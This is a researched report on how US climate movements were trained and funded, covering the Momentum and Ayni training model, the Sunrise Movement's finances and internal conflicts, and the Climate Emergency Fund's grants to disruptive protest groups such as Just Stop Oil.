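Ayni's own budget is harder to isolate because it also acted as fiscal sponsor for Cosecha, an immigrant rights group. In 2020 it reported $970,700 for a program that combined this sponsorship with one of its trainings. In 2024 it spent $958,000 in total, about a quarter of it on salaries and benefits (Impala's *AYNI INSTITUTE INC*).

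### The method

Paul Engler and his brother Mark set out the ideas behind the training in their 2016 book *This Is an Uprising*. Organizers in unions and community groups build relationships one at a time, develop leaders and press officials for specific concessions. Mass protests can change public opinion much faster, but they tend to collapse within months. In the book's conclusion, *We Need to Consciously Spark, Amplify and Harness Mass Protest*, the brothers argue that uprisings are a craft people can learn, and that "hybrid" organizations can carry protest through several waves.

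The institutes' main model was Otpor, the Serbian movement that helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in 2000. Its networks gave local activists wide freedom without splitting the movement, because the activists had all learned the same rules. Progress Pond's *This Is An Uprising* identifies two practices from the book that made this possible, frontloading and mass training.

Frontloading means settling the main decisions before launch. The founders agree on a story (who the movement is for, what has gone wrong and what it wants), a strategy for winning, and a structure that newcomers can copy. Trainers call the result the movement's "DNA". Newcomers learn this plan in a mass training, then go home and start their own groups. Because these groups know the plan, they can act without headquarters' permission.

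The other half of the method is preparation for sudden surges of participation. The Englers borrow the phrase "moment of the whirlwind" from Nicholas von Hoffman, a community organizer who had held meetings for months when the Freedom Rides, the 1961 bus protests against segregation, suddenly filled the church. Momentum's participant guide, adapted in Movement Metrics Research's *Doing the work*, describes a repeating cycle:

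1. Escalation: activists take a public risk or disrupt normal life, which attracts attention and pushes people to take sides.
2. Absorption: the group collects the names of newly interested people and trains them quickly.
3. Preparation: the larger group plans its next action while public interest is low.

Saavedra learned the importance of absorption from his own mistake. A small group called an action and 400 students came, but nobody had planned what to do next or collected phone numbers. In 2010, an activist appeared on Spanish-language television in a T-shirt that asked viewers to text a number, and organizers received 5,000 new contacts, as The Ecologist recounts.

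Trainers also advise choosing demands that people understand immediately, even if officials will not grant them soon. Momentum's guide uses the Keystone XL pipeline as an example of a narrow demand that came to symbolize something larger. Because opponents mobilize too, the Englers suggest judging a round of protest by whether public opinion moved toward the cause and whether the group can attempt something bigger next time (Karlin, *How to Create an “Ecology of Change” by Combining Movement Uprisings*).

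In the training, Engler and Saavedra cite research by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth to say that no campaign between 1900 and 2006 failed once 3.5% of the population took an active, sustained part. In the United States, that is more than 11 million people. Chenoweth studied campaigns to remove governments, expel occupiers or win independence, so the figure is a poor guide to how many people it takes to pass a climate law.

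Published accounts are vague about how long an incubation takes. Cosecha and IfNotNow, a Jewish group opposed to Israel's occupation of Palestinian territory, both launched within about three years of the first Momentum training, so three years is a rough upper limit. The training is short and fairly cheap. The Ecologist found a related online course priced at $200 to $700 and a free series of nine videos. The videos had only 8,700 views in a decade, although Extinction Rebellion adopted the whole approach.

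### Power Shift and Marshall Ganz

Young climate activists had large trainings long before Momentum. The Energy Action Coalition, an alliance of more than 40 groups, held its first Power Shift conference in College Park, Maryland, on November 2–5, 2007. ICT, a Native American news outlet, reported that more than 5,000 students attended, and The Nation's *Power Shift 2009* later put the number above 6,000. The coalition expected over 10,000 people at a second conference in Washington in February 2009. It offered three days of training, strategy and action.

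The 2007 conference ended with a day for lobbying Congress, but Grist reported that many members were away because the session did not resume until 6:30 that evening. The coalition also helped found 1Sky (The Nation's *Climate Change Power Shift*), so some of the students' energy went into the cap-and-trade effort. Power Shift reached more people in one weekend than Momentum did in its first five years. But Momentum tried to give everyone it trained the same plan to spread, while Power Shift's students went home to the separate plans of the coalition's 40 groups. PauseAI now holds training conferences too, but they are far smaller.

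Marshall Ganz, a veteran of the farm workers' union who teaches at Harvard, had a more direct influence on how activists train. He helped design Barack Obama's 2008 field campaign, in which volunteers learned "strategy, story and structure" before recruiting. Saavedra and other immigrant activists used a similar approach. They would go to a town, find about 50 people, form them into teams and leave them with a plan for the next five months.

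### Evidence that training produces movements

By 2019 Momentum had trained more than 1,500 young activists in at least 30 states, according to a VICE profile reposted by the Center for the Working Poor, Engler's nonprofit in Los Angeles. That is about 300 a year. At that rate, training would have cost $1,300 to $1,900 per person in 2018 and 2019 if it had been the institute's only expense.

Three national groups, Cosecha, IfNotNow and Sunrise, came out of this community. Engler's earlier attempts fared worse. In Center for the Working Poor's *The Center has had some Organizational Babies*, he mentions 99Rise, from 2011, as one of a series of efforts, most of which "either fell apart or took on a life of their own." Alumni have also used the skills in other campaigns. Seth Woody, who appears to be the treasurer listed on Momentum's 2018 tax return, was field director of the 2024 campaign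 that urged Michigan Democrats to vote "uncommitted" over the war in Gaza (Waging Nonviolence (2024)).

Sunrise is the strongest case for the method. Everyone on its founding team had taken the training. On November 13, 2018, 200 of its activists, including nearly its entire active leadership, sat in at the office of Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic leader in the House. A week later supporters held more than 100 local actions, and in December 1,500 people joined a second round of sit-ins in Washington. Sunrise had perhaps 20 local hubs before the first sit-in and hundreds by the following spring. Two of its founders, Jaye and Lawrence, write in *Understanding Sunrise, Part 2* (2022) that their training "kicked in" when the calls came. Saavedra's untrained group had lost its 400 students in a similar situation.

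But the training alone did not produce that surge. Sunrise had been using the method since 2017 and was still tiny. Its breakthrough came when Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a newly elected member of Congress already attracting wide attention, joined the sit-in. Jaye and Lawrence also credit electoral campaigning and the online methods for managing volunteers that 350.org and Bernie Sanders's 2016 campaign had developed. Sunrise tried school presentations and "time capsules" before finding that filmed confrontations with politicians worked best.

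Selection also makes the institutes' effect hard to judge. People who spend several days learning how to start a movement are already unusually likely to start one, and the Sunrise founders had years of experience in earlier climate campaigns. A fair success rate would have to include every team that began designing a movement and gave up. An institute is also not necessary for rapid growth, since Step It Up spread across the country seven years before Momentum began.

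The Englers' historical comparison is more persuasive. Martin Luther King Jr.'s organization joined protests in Albany, Georgia, in 1961 and achieved little. It studied the failure, planned a careful escalation against downtown stores in Birmingham, Alabama, and won there in 1963. The same people did better the second time, which suggests that they had acquired a skill. But Albany's police chief avoided violence in front of the cameras, while Birmingham's used dogs and fire hoses, so good planning explains only part of the difference. Together, the cases suggest that training can help a group keep the people a surge brings in, but they offer much less support for the idea that training can create the surge.

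### Loose structure and burnout

The most informative criticism comes from Jaye and Lawrence themselves, who say that Momentum promised a hybrid of mass protest and patient organizing but never gave a step-by-step template for it, and that few people in its early community had much experience with patient organizing. *The Sunrise Movement's Hybrid Organizing*, a 2020 student thesis, described Sunrise as the hybrid its founders intended, at least in theory, but in practice the group combined protest with election work. When the pandemic stopped public gatherings, many hubs had no local campaign to fall back on, and some dissolved. The two founders wish they had invested more in local organizing in 2019.

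Their second complaint concerns power. Trainers correctly told new members that any three people could act in Sunrise's name, but said less about the steering committee of about ten people who controlled the money, the message and the national campaigns. In *Understanding Sunrise* (Lawrence and Jaye), the founders call this "a lie of omission" and say it led to growing tension as volunteers asked for more openness and more input into national work. A former member of the hubs' council wrote in The Princeton Progressive that national staff overrode the council's objections to a plan that would have supported only 50 of some 500 hubs. Momentum had taught that local groups needed no central coordination. Sunrise's founders rejected that advice but kept the language, so Momentum deserves only part of the blame.

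Burnout came mainly from "movement housing", another idea that circulated at Momentum. In 2018 more than 70 young people lived in eight shared houses for three or six months, on small stipends, while they campaigned in the midterm elections. Many of Sunrise's most committed leaders came from the houses, as did most of the people at the Pelosi sit-in. Joining was easier for people with savings. As Sunrise hired salaried staff to do similar work, the residents came to see themselves as an "exploited workforce", and Sunrise ended the program after its third group.

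Midwest Socialist's *Break the Cycle* (2025) claims that the Momentum model was "made for grant cycles" and argues for developing members as political leaders more slowly. Momentum does depend on contributions (grants and other donations), which made up over 90% of its revenue in every year from 2018 to 2024 except 2019. But that doesn't show that donors shaped the method, which its founders took largely from Serbia and the civil rights movement.

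Momentum seems to have taken some of the criticism seriously, since Lawrence was on its board by 2022. Sunrise has worked on a new structure with the Leading Change Network, which grew out of Ganz's teaching.

### The institutes in 2026

Momentum is larger than when it trained Sunrise's founders, but its finances have weakened. In 2024 it spent $224,000 more than it received and cut its salary bill by about a quarter. It ended the year with $1.48 million, enough for about 11 months of spending. The Ford Foundation has since supported it with $575,000 for the two years to August 2026. That averages $287,500 a year, nearly a fifth of Momentum's 2024 spending, so the end of the grant leaves a large gap unless Ford has renewed it.

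Ayni's revenue rose by 65% in 2025 to $2.24 million, and it spent $1.38 million, according to Grantable's *Ayni Institute Inc*. Its current program extends well beyond protest. In a message to supporters, Saavedra advertised a course on designing new organizations, planned to start in March 2026, and workshops on managing stress and handling transitions.

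## The Sunrise Movement from 2017

When Sunrise Movement activists sat in at Nancy Pelosi's office in November 2018, the group had about 16 full-time staff and had raised roughly $1 million since its launch. Its annual revenue reached nearly $19 million in both 2020 and 2021, when Sunrise was already losing momentum.

### The year before launch

Twelve young climate activists began planning Sunrise in early 2016. Lawrence (2022), in *Understanding Sunrise, Part 1*, describes a year of strategic planning, while Matthews, Bowlin and Hulac (2018), in *Inside the Sunrise Movement (it didn’t happen by accident)*, report nine months of planning before the public launch in April 2017.

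Several founders came from the divestment campaign that 350.org had launched in 2012. Sara Blazevic had led a 33-day sit-in at Swarthmore College, and Varshini Prakash had led a protest at the University of Massachusetts where police arrested 34 people. Both worked with a national network of student divestment groups. Another founder, Dyanna Jaye, had led young activists at the 2015 Paris climate conference. 350.org also provided some of Sunrise's early funding.

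Sunrise could accept tax-deductible gifts from its first day because an existing charity, U.S. Climate Plan, became the Sunrise Movement Education Fund. In 2013 Evan Weber, a student at Wesleyan University, won a $30,000 grant with a classmate and a visiting professor to spend the summer writing a national climate plan. The Sierra Club lent them space in its Washington office. They incorporated the charity in January 2014 to promote the plan, and Weber waited tables and made bicycle deliveries while trying to get it going. The charity paid Weber $18,585 in 2015 and $19,830 in 2016, and paid no other officer, according to ProPublica's *Sunrise Movement Education Fund*. It spent $90,065 in 2016.

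The founders wanted a federal climate law within five years. They had planned for a Hillary Clinton presidency, and when Donald Trump won, they turned to 2021 as the next realistic opportunity. Their strategy suited a group with little money. They planned to stage protests that people could film and share, expecting perhaps one in 20 to reach a large audience, and to ally with the left wing of the Democratic Party. They also wanted a demand vague enough for many groups to support, which they later found in the Green New Deal.

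### The two legal entities

Sunrise raised money through two organizations, so the accounts of either one show only part of its funding. The 501(c)(4), also called the Sunrise Movement, had revenue of $77,791 in 2017, according to ProPublica's *Sunrise Movement*. The education fund, a 501(c)(3), received another $208,584 that year. Together they spent about $263,000, or $360,000 in 2026 dollars. The education fund paid $38,157 in wages, roughly one modest salary, so most of the founders probably worked for little or nothing.

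The education fund filed two different returns for 2018. The first reported revenue of $716,683 and spending of $642,800. After an audit, the fund filed an amended return, which appears on Siviq's *Sunrise Movement Education Fund*, with revenue of $591,764 and spending of $360,594. The first return included $273,319 in fees for services, and the amended one included none. Shared staff probably explain the difference. A later return describes an arrangement in which the fund employs people who also work for the 501(c)(4), which reimburses it. The first return probably counted those reimbursements as income and the staff time as the fund's own cost.

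On the audited figures, the two organizations together received $1.18 million in 2018 and spent $773,000, or about $1 million in 2026 dollars.

### Money and staff in 2018

William Lawrence, a co-founder and the development director at the time, said Sunrise had raised just under $1 million in 2018, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Sunrise Movement is Shaking Up the Climate Debate* (2019). That is consistent with the $981,199 in donations on the two organizations' original returns. The audit raised the total to $1.13 million, partly by adding gifts that donors had promised but not yet paid.

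Institutions supplied about 55% of Sunrise's 2018 budget, individuals 35% and nonprofit partners the rest. On a total of $981,199, the first two shares would be about $540,000 and $340,000. The early backers included the Wallace Global Fund, which had been important to the divestment campaign; the small Winslow Foundation; and the Rockefeller Family Fund, 1Sky's former fiscal sponsor. None of the three had sponsored "Design to Win". The Sierra Club Foundation gave $50,000, and the Sierra Club rented Sunrise an office.

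Donations surged after the November sit-in, so some of the money from individuals arrived too late to pay for it. Before the sit-in, Sunrise must have been somewhat poorer and more dependent on foundations than the annual figures suggest.

Staff counts differ for the reasons given earlier. Lawrence and Jaye counted a dozen salaried staff in 2018. Sunrise officials reported about 16 full-time staff that December, and the education fund's return lists 22 people who received wages at any point in the year. Salaries depended on what each person said they needed to live on. Prakash, the executive director, received $24,000.

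Sunrise had far fewer staff than midterm fellows living in its shared houses. Lawrence and Jaye count more than 70 fellows, and Matthews and colleagues count about 85. Sunrise asked donors to sponsor a fellow's living expenses at $800 a month. If that was the true cost, the program cost between $168,000 (70 fellows for three months) and $408,000 (85 for six), or about a fifth to half of Sunrise's spending that year. The same money would have paid for only a handful of organizers at ordinary salaries.

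### The Pelosi sit-in

Sunrise chose November 13, 2018, because Congress was returning after the elections and no other group was likely to be ready. The activists wanted Pelosi, who was about to become Speaker of the House, to create a committee with the power to write Green New Deal legislation. Police arrested 51 of them.

Ocasio-Cortez's arrival drew national attention to the sit-in. Sunrise had backed her in the primary, and she had signed its pledge to refuse money from the fossil fuel industry. Lawrence and Jaye believe that without the fellowship, Sunrise would not have had enough people for the sit-in or the credibility to form an alliance with her. If they are right, the small early budget mattered because it let dozens of young people work on politics full-time for months before the sit-in.

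Sunrise then added 90 hubs to its existing 20 or so within six weeks. In the same period, 1,140 people signed up to donate monthly. Its Twitter following tripled to about 30,000. Support for the Green New Deal in the House rose from nearly 20 members in early December to more than 45 a month later.

The reaction in Congress was mixed. Two senior Democrats who expected to lead the existing energy and natural resources committees questioned the plan to give a new committee lawmaking power. Carlos Curbelo, a Republican who supported climate action, called Sunrise's tactics "truly deplorable."

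### When the large grants arrived

In January 2019 Sunrise hoped to raise $2.5 million for the year, and it received $8.1 million. Only part of this has a known source. InfluenceWatch's *Sunrise Movement*, a profile by a conservative watchdog, lists about $630,000 in 2019 grants to the 501(c)(4). The largest were $200,000 from the Grove Action Fund and $175,000 from Tides Advocacy.

The big climate foundations were slower to fund Sunrise. Inside Philanthropy observed in January 2019 that the philanthropic establishment had yet to get involved, and Lawrence thought some funders found grassroots organizing "a little foreign". Two sponsors of "Design to Win" gave money in 2020. Packard gave $850,000 and $250,000 that year (Packard Foundation's *Sunrise Movement Education Fund*), and Hewlett gave $500,000 in August, 21 months after the sit-in (Hewlett Foundation's *Sunrise Movement Education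 Fund*).

The Cabin Road Foundation, a less familiar donor, made two grants worth $10 million in 2020 and 2021, according to Grantable's *Sunrise Movement Education Fund*. That was 38% of the education fund's revenue for those two years. Hewlett's grants from 2020 to 2023 came to $1.35 million.

Small donors were also still giving. Sunrise Movement's *Sunrise Fundraising Principles* reports $600,000 in online donations from March to June 2020, with an average gift of about $22, which implies roughly 27,000 gifts. Even at that rate all year, online donations would have totaled about a tenth of Sunrise's 2020 revenue.

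The education fund also filed two returns for 2020, with revenue of $11.7 million on the original and $19.3 million on the amended one. Most of the difference is timing, because the amended return includes $8.8 million that donors had promised but not yet paid by year-end, while the original includes only $0.3 million. The fund's 2021 return starts from the balance on the original return, so adding the amended 2020 revenue to the $14.7 million reported for 2021 counts about $9.8 million twice.

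The table below uses the original 2020 revenue for that reason. It gives a range for 2020 spending because the two returns also divide staff costs differently. The 2024 figures combine the education fund's return with the 501(c)(4)'s return, from Grantable's *Sunrise Movement*. The 2022 figures leave out $150,000 that the education fund gave the 501(c)(4).

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Paid staff | Local groups | Main events |
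|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $0.12 million | $0.09 million | Weber | None | Founders plan the group |
| 2017 | $0.29 million | $0.26 million | Very few | A few | Launch in April |
| 2018 | $1.18 million | $0.77 million | 12 to 16, plus 70 to 85 fellows | About 20 before the sit-in; 90 more within six weeks | Midterm campaign; Pelosi sit-in on November 13 |
| 2019 | $8.1 million | $4.2 million | Over 50 | Hundreds by spring | Green New Deal resolution in February; fellowship ends |
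| 2020 | $18.7 million | $6.4–8.7 million | Over 100 | Some dissolve after March | Sanders's defeat; pandemic; Hewlett and Packard grants |
| 2021 | $18.8 million | $12.4 million | – | – | Second Cabin Road grant; Lawrence and Jaye resign |
| 2022 | $8.2 million | $12.4 million | 109 at some point in the year | Coaching for the ten strongest | Federal climate law in August |
| 2023 | $7.4 million | $9.5 million | Pay falls by 37% | – | New executive director |
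| 2024 | $6.3 million | $6.2 million | – | – | Sunrise withholds endorsement of Biden |

Sunrise first received modest grants that paid for planning and a midterm campaign. The sit-in then brought attention and volunteers, and the multimillion-dollar grants followed one to three years later.

### Conflict and decline

As the salaried staff grew, its interests diverged from those of both the national leaders and the volunteers. Sunrise's leaders took classes from the Management Center, a consulting firm for nonprofits, and adopted formal goals and reporting lines. Employees formed a union, which Sunrise recognized in December 2020. In Lawrence and Jaye's account, the managers and the union both shifted Sunrise's attention away from the volunteers and toward relations between employer and employee.

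When volunteers or staff objected to national decisions, leaders set up committees to study the problem but rejected any proposal that would have reduced their own authority. They feared that handing power to members would cause chaos while a federal law could still pass. Lawrence and Jaye left the leadership in 2021.

That June, the former creative director, Alex O'Keefe, claimed that Sunrise had fired him for accusing colleagues of ignoring Black members and serving self-interested donors. Prakash replied that O'Keefe had not shown up for work in months. Packard gave Sunrise a third grant that year, $45,000 for "the facilitation of transformative conversations".

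Sunrise's revenue fell by more than half in 2022, after the Cabin Road grants, but it kept spending at the 2021 level. Sunrise made cuts in 2023, when wages and executive pay across the two organizations fell to $4.4 million, from $6.9 million in 2022. A drop that large almost certainly means many fewer staff, although the tax returns do not separate layoffs from people who left without being replaced.

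### Whether the money helped or harmed

In January 2019 Lawrence told Inside Philanthropy that Sunrise cared more about how many volunteers it could engage than how many staff it could hire. Within two years it had over 100 staff. He and Jaye later wrote that media access, political contacts and a "seemingly endless pool of philanthropic money" had distracted the group from recruiting and keeping members. This criticism deserves some weight because Lawrence had been in charge of raising the money.

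The tax returns give it limited support. Between 2018 and 2020, the number of people on the education fund's payroll at some point in the year rose from 22 to 157, while the fund's estimate of its volunteers rose only from 1,000 to 1,808. But the fund estimated 3,500 volunteers on its 2022 return, when the founders say the ranks had shrunk, so the volunteer estimates are evidently too rough to settle the matter.

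Other problems, which Sunrise would have faced even with less money, could explain much of the decline. Sunrise had planned a year of growing school strikes for 2020, followed by a large voter drive and an even larger strike after the election. In March, Bernie Sanders's presidential campaign, which Sunrise had endorsed, effectively lost its chance of winning, and the pandemic made it impossible to gather crowds. Lawrence thinks the founders had underestimated how much of their energy came from Sanders's supporters. He also thinks the vagueness of the Green New Deal became a handicap, because it had let members with different aims avoid choosing among them.

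The money also paid for useful work. In 2019 Sunrise hired leaders for programs in high schools, colleges and Latino communities, which made its national leadership more diverse. During the 2020 primaries, its volunteers made millions of calls for congressional candidates who supported the Green New Deal (Jaye and Lawrence). Lawrence and Jaye call the 2022 climate law Sunrise's biggest legislative victory, though so many groups and politicians contributed to it that Sunrise's share is impossible to measure. Sunrise also needed the extra money to replace stipends with proper salaries, which many fellows reasonably wanted.

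There is little evidence that donors dictated Sunrise's strategy. The group says it turned down checks from people who expected a say in its plans, and the main Hewlett and Packard grants were for general support. O'Keefe's accusation is the main evidence that donors did have control, but Prakash disputed his account of the firing. A more convincing explanation is that grants let the national leaders run a large operation without needing members' money or consent. As a remedy, Lawrence and Jaye proposed that members elect their leaders and set the strategy. They did not suggest that Sunrise should have refused the grants.

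The speed and terms of the funding probably made matters worse. Sunrise's staff grew about eightfold in two years, before it had settled how members would take part in decisions. Hewlett's $500,000 grant and Packard's $1.1 million grant each covered only 12 months, which is a poor basis for hiring permanent employees. Hewlett apparently saw the risk, because it also made a grant to help Sunrise with financial planning during its "rapid growth" (Hewlett Foundation). The money seems to have increased Sunrise's political reach but made an existing structural weakness harder to fix. The same amount spread over more years might have done less damage.

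### From 2023 to 2026

Aru Shiney-Ajay succeeded Prakash as executive director in October 2023. The education fund received $3.7 million in 2024 and spent $4.7 million, according to Grantable. Grants that year from the Sequoia Climate and Freedom Together foundations equaled about 40% of its revenue. The fund still had $9.7 million in net assets at year's end, enough for about two years of spending at that rate, although donors may have restricted how Sunrise can use much of it. By financial measures, Sunrise had shrunk a great deal from its peak, but its two organizations together still spent more in 2024, adjusted for inflation, than in 2019, when its influence was growing fastest.

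Sunrise has since widened its aims. In 2025 it campaigned for state laws that would make fossil fuel companies pay for climate damage, and planned school strikes and other protests ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. That September it announced that its hubs had approved a broader focus on opposing the Trump administration. Shiney-Ajay argued that climate progress was impossible under an authoritarian government. In October 2026 Sunrise was a partner in Irreplaceable's national walkout to freeze AI.

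## The Climate Emergency Fund and money for disruptive protest

In July 2019, eight months after Sunrise's sit-in at Nancy Pelosi's office, a few wealthy Americans started the Climate Emergency Fund to pay for disruptive protest, which established foundations avoided. This kind of protest interrupts ordinary life, for example by blocking a road or stopping a sports event, and participants often expect arrest. The fund has no endowment and gives out money it raises from other donors. It raised about $27 million through 2025, roughly half of Michael Bloomberg's first pledge to the Sierra Club. It provided seed funding for Just Stop Oil, a British group that became famous for throwing soup at a Van Gogh painting.

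### Founders and first donors

The founders included the investor Trevor Neilson, the documentary filmmaker Rory Kennedy, and Aileen Getty, whose family made its fortune in oil. Giving Compass reports that they saw street protest as crucial to climate politics and thought environmental donors had long overlooked it. Climate Emergency Fund's *2023 Annual Report* cites a ClimateWorks estimate that only 1% of European foundation giving went to grassroots groups and movement building, and disruptive groups received only part of that.

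Supporters had pledged $600,000 by the launch, including $500,000 from Getty, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Aileen Getty and Rory Kennedy Lead New Climate Fund* (2019). The founders hoped to raise at least 100 times their initial sum, or about $62.5 million, within months (Conley, *Philanthropists to Raise $62.5 Million for Extinction Rebellion and School Strikers*). Sarah Ezzy, a board member, admitted in *The Energy 202* (2019), a newsletter on the fund's website, that giving to this kind of protest "can be a little scary because it is disruptive."

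The fund's 2019 revenue was $2.38 million ($3.1 million in 2026 dollars), according to InfluenceWatch's *Climate Emergency Fund*. In its first months it made 26 grants worth about $800,000 to groups ranging from 350.org to Extinction Rebellion.

### Donations, grants and staff since 2019

The figures below for 2020 and 2021 come from Climate Emergency Fund's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2021, and those for 2022, 2023 and 2024 come from its returns for those years. The 2025 figures are unaudited and come from its *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

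| Year | Contributions | Grants | Total spending | Employees | People grantees mobilized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $2.38 million (all revenue) | About $0.8 million | $0.84 million | – | – |
| 2020 | $1.45 million | $1.83 million | $2.21 million | – | – |
| 2021 | $2.30 million | $1.34 million | $1.82 million | 3 | – |
| 2022 | $6.09 million | $5.00 million | $6.06 million | 5 | 47,000 |
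| 2023 | $4.78 million | $3.60 million | $4.68 million | 7 | 214,000 |
| 2024 | $5.56 million | $4.32 million | $5.37 million | 8 | 61,000 |
| 2025 | $4.64 million | $4.10 million | $5.18 million | 4 listed | 110,000 |

In early 2022 the fund decided to support only groups that use disruptive tactics or directly help others use them. Contributions more than doubled that year. The narrower policy may have attracted donors, but so may the news coverage that Just Stop Oil received for much of 2022.

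Almost 2,000 people and institutions gave to the Climate Emergency Fund in 2023, among them the film director Adam McKay and Abigail Disney, an heir to the Disney fortune. Most donors are anonymous, so it is unclear how much the fund depends on a few of them. At the end of 2025 the fund had $1.38 million in assets, enough for about three months at that year's rate of spending.

### What a grant pays for

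Applicants to the Climate Emergency Fund must use disruption in their campaigns or support groups that do, for instance with training, press work or technology. Grants typically range from $25,000 to $85,000, according to the fund's *Apply for a grant*, and the fund strongly recommends asking for less than $100,000. Applicants need legal nonprofit status or a fiscal sponsor. The fund responds within six weeks, which is quick for a foundation and suits activists whose group may have formed only in the past few months.

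Grants pay for recruitment, training, press support and art supplies. According to Climate Emergency Fund's *Frequently Asked Questions*, many grantees are volunteer groups that use the money to hire a few full-time coordinators, while protesters are unpaid. The fund does not pay for litigation, bail, political campaigns or anything illegal. These limits are tighter than its original plan, which included "legal support" for activists, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported in 2019.

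The rules on illegal activity protect the fund's status as a 501(c)(3). In 1975 the Internal Revenue Service refused charitable status to an antiwar group because organizing traffic blockades was a major part of its work, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Protest or Riot?* (2025) recounts. Blockades are also a standard tactic of the fund's grantees. A charity that directly supports unlawful acts can lose its tax exemption, so the fund keeps its money away from the acts themselves:

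1. The grantee signs an agreement to remain strictly nonviolent and to spend the grant only on legal activities.
2. The fund approves a budget before it sends any money.
3. At the end of the grant, the grantee accounts for its spending against each line of that budget.

The separation is partly artificial in practice, because a grant that pays a coordinator to recruit and train 200 people who then block a highway has helped to block the highway. Legally, though, the distinction matters. Robert Post, a constitutional scholar at Yale, told The Chronicle that prosecutors could hardly hold a funder liable for violence at a protest unless it was on the scene urging people to break the law at that moment. The fund's tax status is probably at greater risk than its officers, because tax officials look at an organization's intentions and the fund openly favors disruption. Its best defense is that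 a protest can be disruptive without being illegal.

### Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil

Extinction Rebellion got started without the fund. Its supporters brought parts of central London to a halt in April 2019, three months before the fund existed.

The fund later supported several of the movement's national groups, which raise their own money. In 2022 it gave $206,000 for an American Extinction Rebellion project, through a charity in Maryland. In 2023 it helped Extinction Rebellion Netherlands run a recruitment drive before activists blocked a highway into The Hague for 27 days. Police made more than 9,000 arrests. The Dutch parliament then ordered a plan for phasing out fossil fuel subsidies, but not the phase-out itself. The fund calls this one of the climate movement's largest victories. These grants are too scattered to support a meaningful estimate of the fund's share of the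 whole movement's income.

The Climate Emergency Fund gave Just Stop Oil seed funding before the group's launch in April 2022, when activists demanded that Britain issue no new licenses for oil and gas in the North Sea. Just Stop Oil also shared a co-founder, Roger Hallam, with Extinction Rebellion and, like 1Sky after Step It Up, could recruit people who had taken part in earlier protests.

Just Stop Oil had raised and spent about $6.3 million by July 2024, according to Climate Emergency Fund's *The evidence*. That is about $2.8 million a year, close to what 350.org spent in fiscal 2012, before adjusting for inflation. It is uncertain how much came from the fund because its 2022 tax return gives only a combined total of $3.16 million for all British recipients. That total is half of the $6.3 million, but it probably includes grants to other British groups, and it excludes any grants to Just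 Stop Oil in 2023 and 2024. The fund was evidently a major early donor but may not have been the main one.

The number of people the fund paid is just as hard to establish, because grantees report attendance, training and press coverage, and the fund does not publish a count of paid organizers. Its 74 grants in 2022 averaged about $67,500, enough for one or two modest salaries for a year if a group spent it all on wages.

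### Cost per participant

Climate Emergency Fund's *Case Statement* (2026) puts the number of people its grantees mobilized from 2022 to 2025 at more than 440,000. Over those four years it made grants of about $17 million:

$17,000,000 ÷ 440,000 ≈ $39 per participant.

The yearly figures range from $17 in 2023 to $106 in 2022. Including the fund's running costs raises the four-year average to $48.

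Even $48 understates the full cost of getting someone to a protest, because most grantees have other donors and the figure leaves out volunteers' time, fines, lawyers and days in jail. The attendance figures come from the grantees themselves and probably count many people more than once, as in the Netherlands, where protesters returned to the same highway day after day. The total of 214,000 in the 2023 tax return also includes people who received training.

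Another reason the fund would object to this measure is that it cares more about attention than crowd size. It compared its grantees and found that the median disruptive project had 135 media reports, while the median non-disruptive one had eight. Per $1,000 of grant money, the medians were 3.04 and 0.11 reports. But the fund chose both sets of grantees, and it mostly compared projects from before its 2022 change of policy with projects from after it, when the news was different. Counting reports also gives hostile articles the same weight as friendly ones.

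### Estimates of emissions avoided

The fund claims that every dollar spent on Just Stop Oil kept at least 27.3 tons of carbon dioxide (or the equivalent in other gases) in the ground. The Labour Party promised to stop issuing new North Sea licenses and won the 2024 election, and the fund estimates that this will prevent 1.7 billion tons of emissions. Dividing that by the group's spending gives a much larger number than the one it publishes:

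1,700,000,000 tons ÷ $6,300,000 ≈ 270 tons per dollar.

The published figure is about a tenth of this, so the fund seems to credit Just Stop Oil with roughly 10% of the result. "Design to Win" was less cautious and credited earlier grants with each entire reduction. But the 10% is a guess about why a political party adopted a policy, and the fund's estimate depends almost entirely on it. Other countries may also sell more oil to replace some of what Britain leaves in the ground, and a later government could start issuing licenses again.

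Choosing Just Stop Oil after the fact makes the return look even better. The fund supported 136 organizations between 2022 and 2025, and a donor in early 2022 could not have known which of them could later claim a change in national policy. The fund compares its figure for Just Stop Oil with an estimate of 0.1 to 1 ton per dollar for the Clean Air Task Force, a highly rated climate charity. It would be fairer to compare that charity with all the fund's grantees combined.

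Outside estimates are lower but still favorable. The fund cites a 2021 analysis by Giving Green, a climate charity evaluator, that put the benefit of protest through its effect on legislation at up to 6 tons per dollar. It also cites a Stanford Social Innovation Review article that found gifts to Extinction Rebellion or Sunrise 6 to 12 times as effective as gifts to top-rated climate charities.

Estimates based on legislation generally multiply the emissions a law would prevent by how much protest raises the law's chance of passing, then divide by the money spent. Analysts can estimate the emissions reasonably well and look up the spending, but the effect of protest on the law's chances is much harder to know. If protest raised those chances by 0.1 percentage points rather than 1 point, the benefit per dollar would be a tenth as large.

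The evidence on local campaigns is more direct. The fund cites a 2020 study by Temper and colleagues of several hundred campaigns against fossil fuel projects. In that study, 26% of the fracking projects that activists opposed were canceled, though some would probably have failed anyway.

### Whether disruption alienates the public

The Climate Emergency Fund argues that disruptive protest can make people take climate change more seriously even if they dislike the protesters. It cites a YouGov poll in which the number of Britons naming the environment as a top issue rose by 12% after the April 2019 protests, and a German study by Brehm and Gruhl (2024) that found people were 1.2% more likely to report concern two weeks after a climate protest. The German effect is small, and both results measure concern about the climate rather than support for a particular policy. The fund concedes that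 a rise in public support "is not guaranteed". Many people, including some who want stronger climate policy, think disruptive protest turns the public against the cause. Drivers stuck behind a blockade may well blame the activists, and politicians can win votes by promising to punish protesters.

### Donations after the prison sentences

In July 2024 a London court sentenced Hallam to five years in prison and four other Just Stop Oil activists to four years each for planning to block the M25, the motorway around London. Under its own rules, the fund could not have paid for their defense. Just Stop Oil disbanded in 2025, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review.

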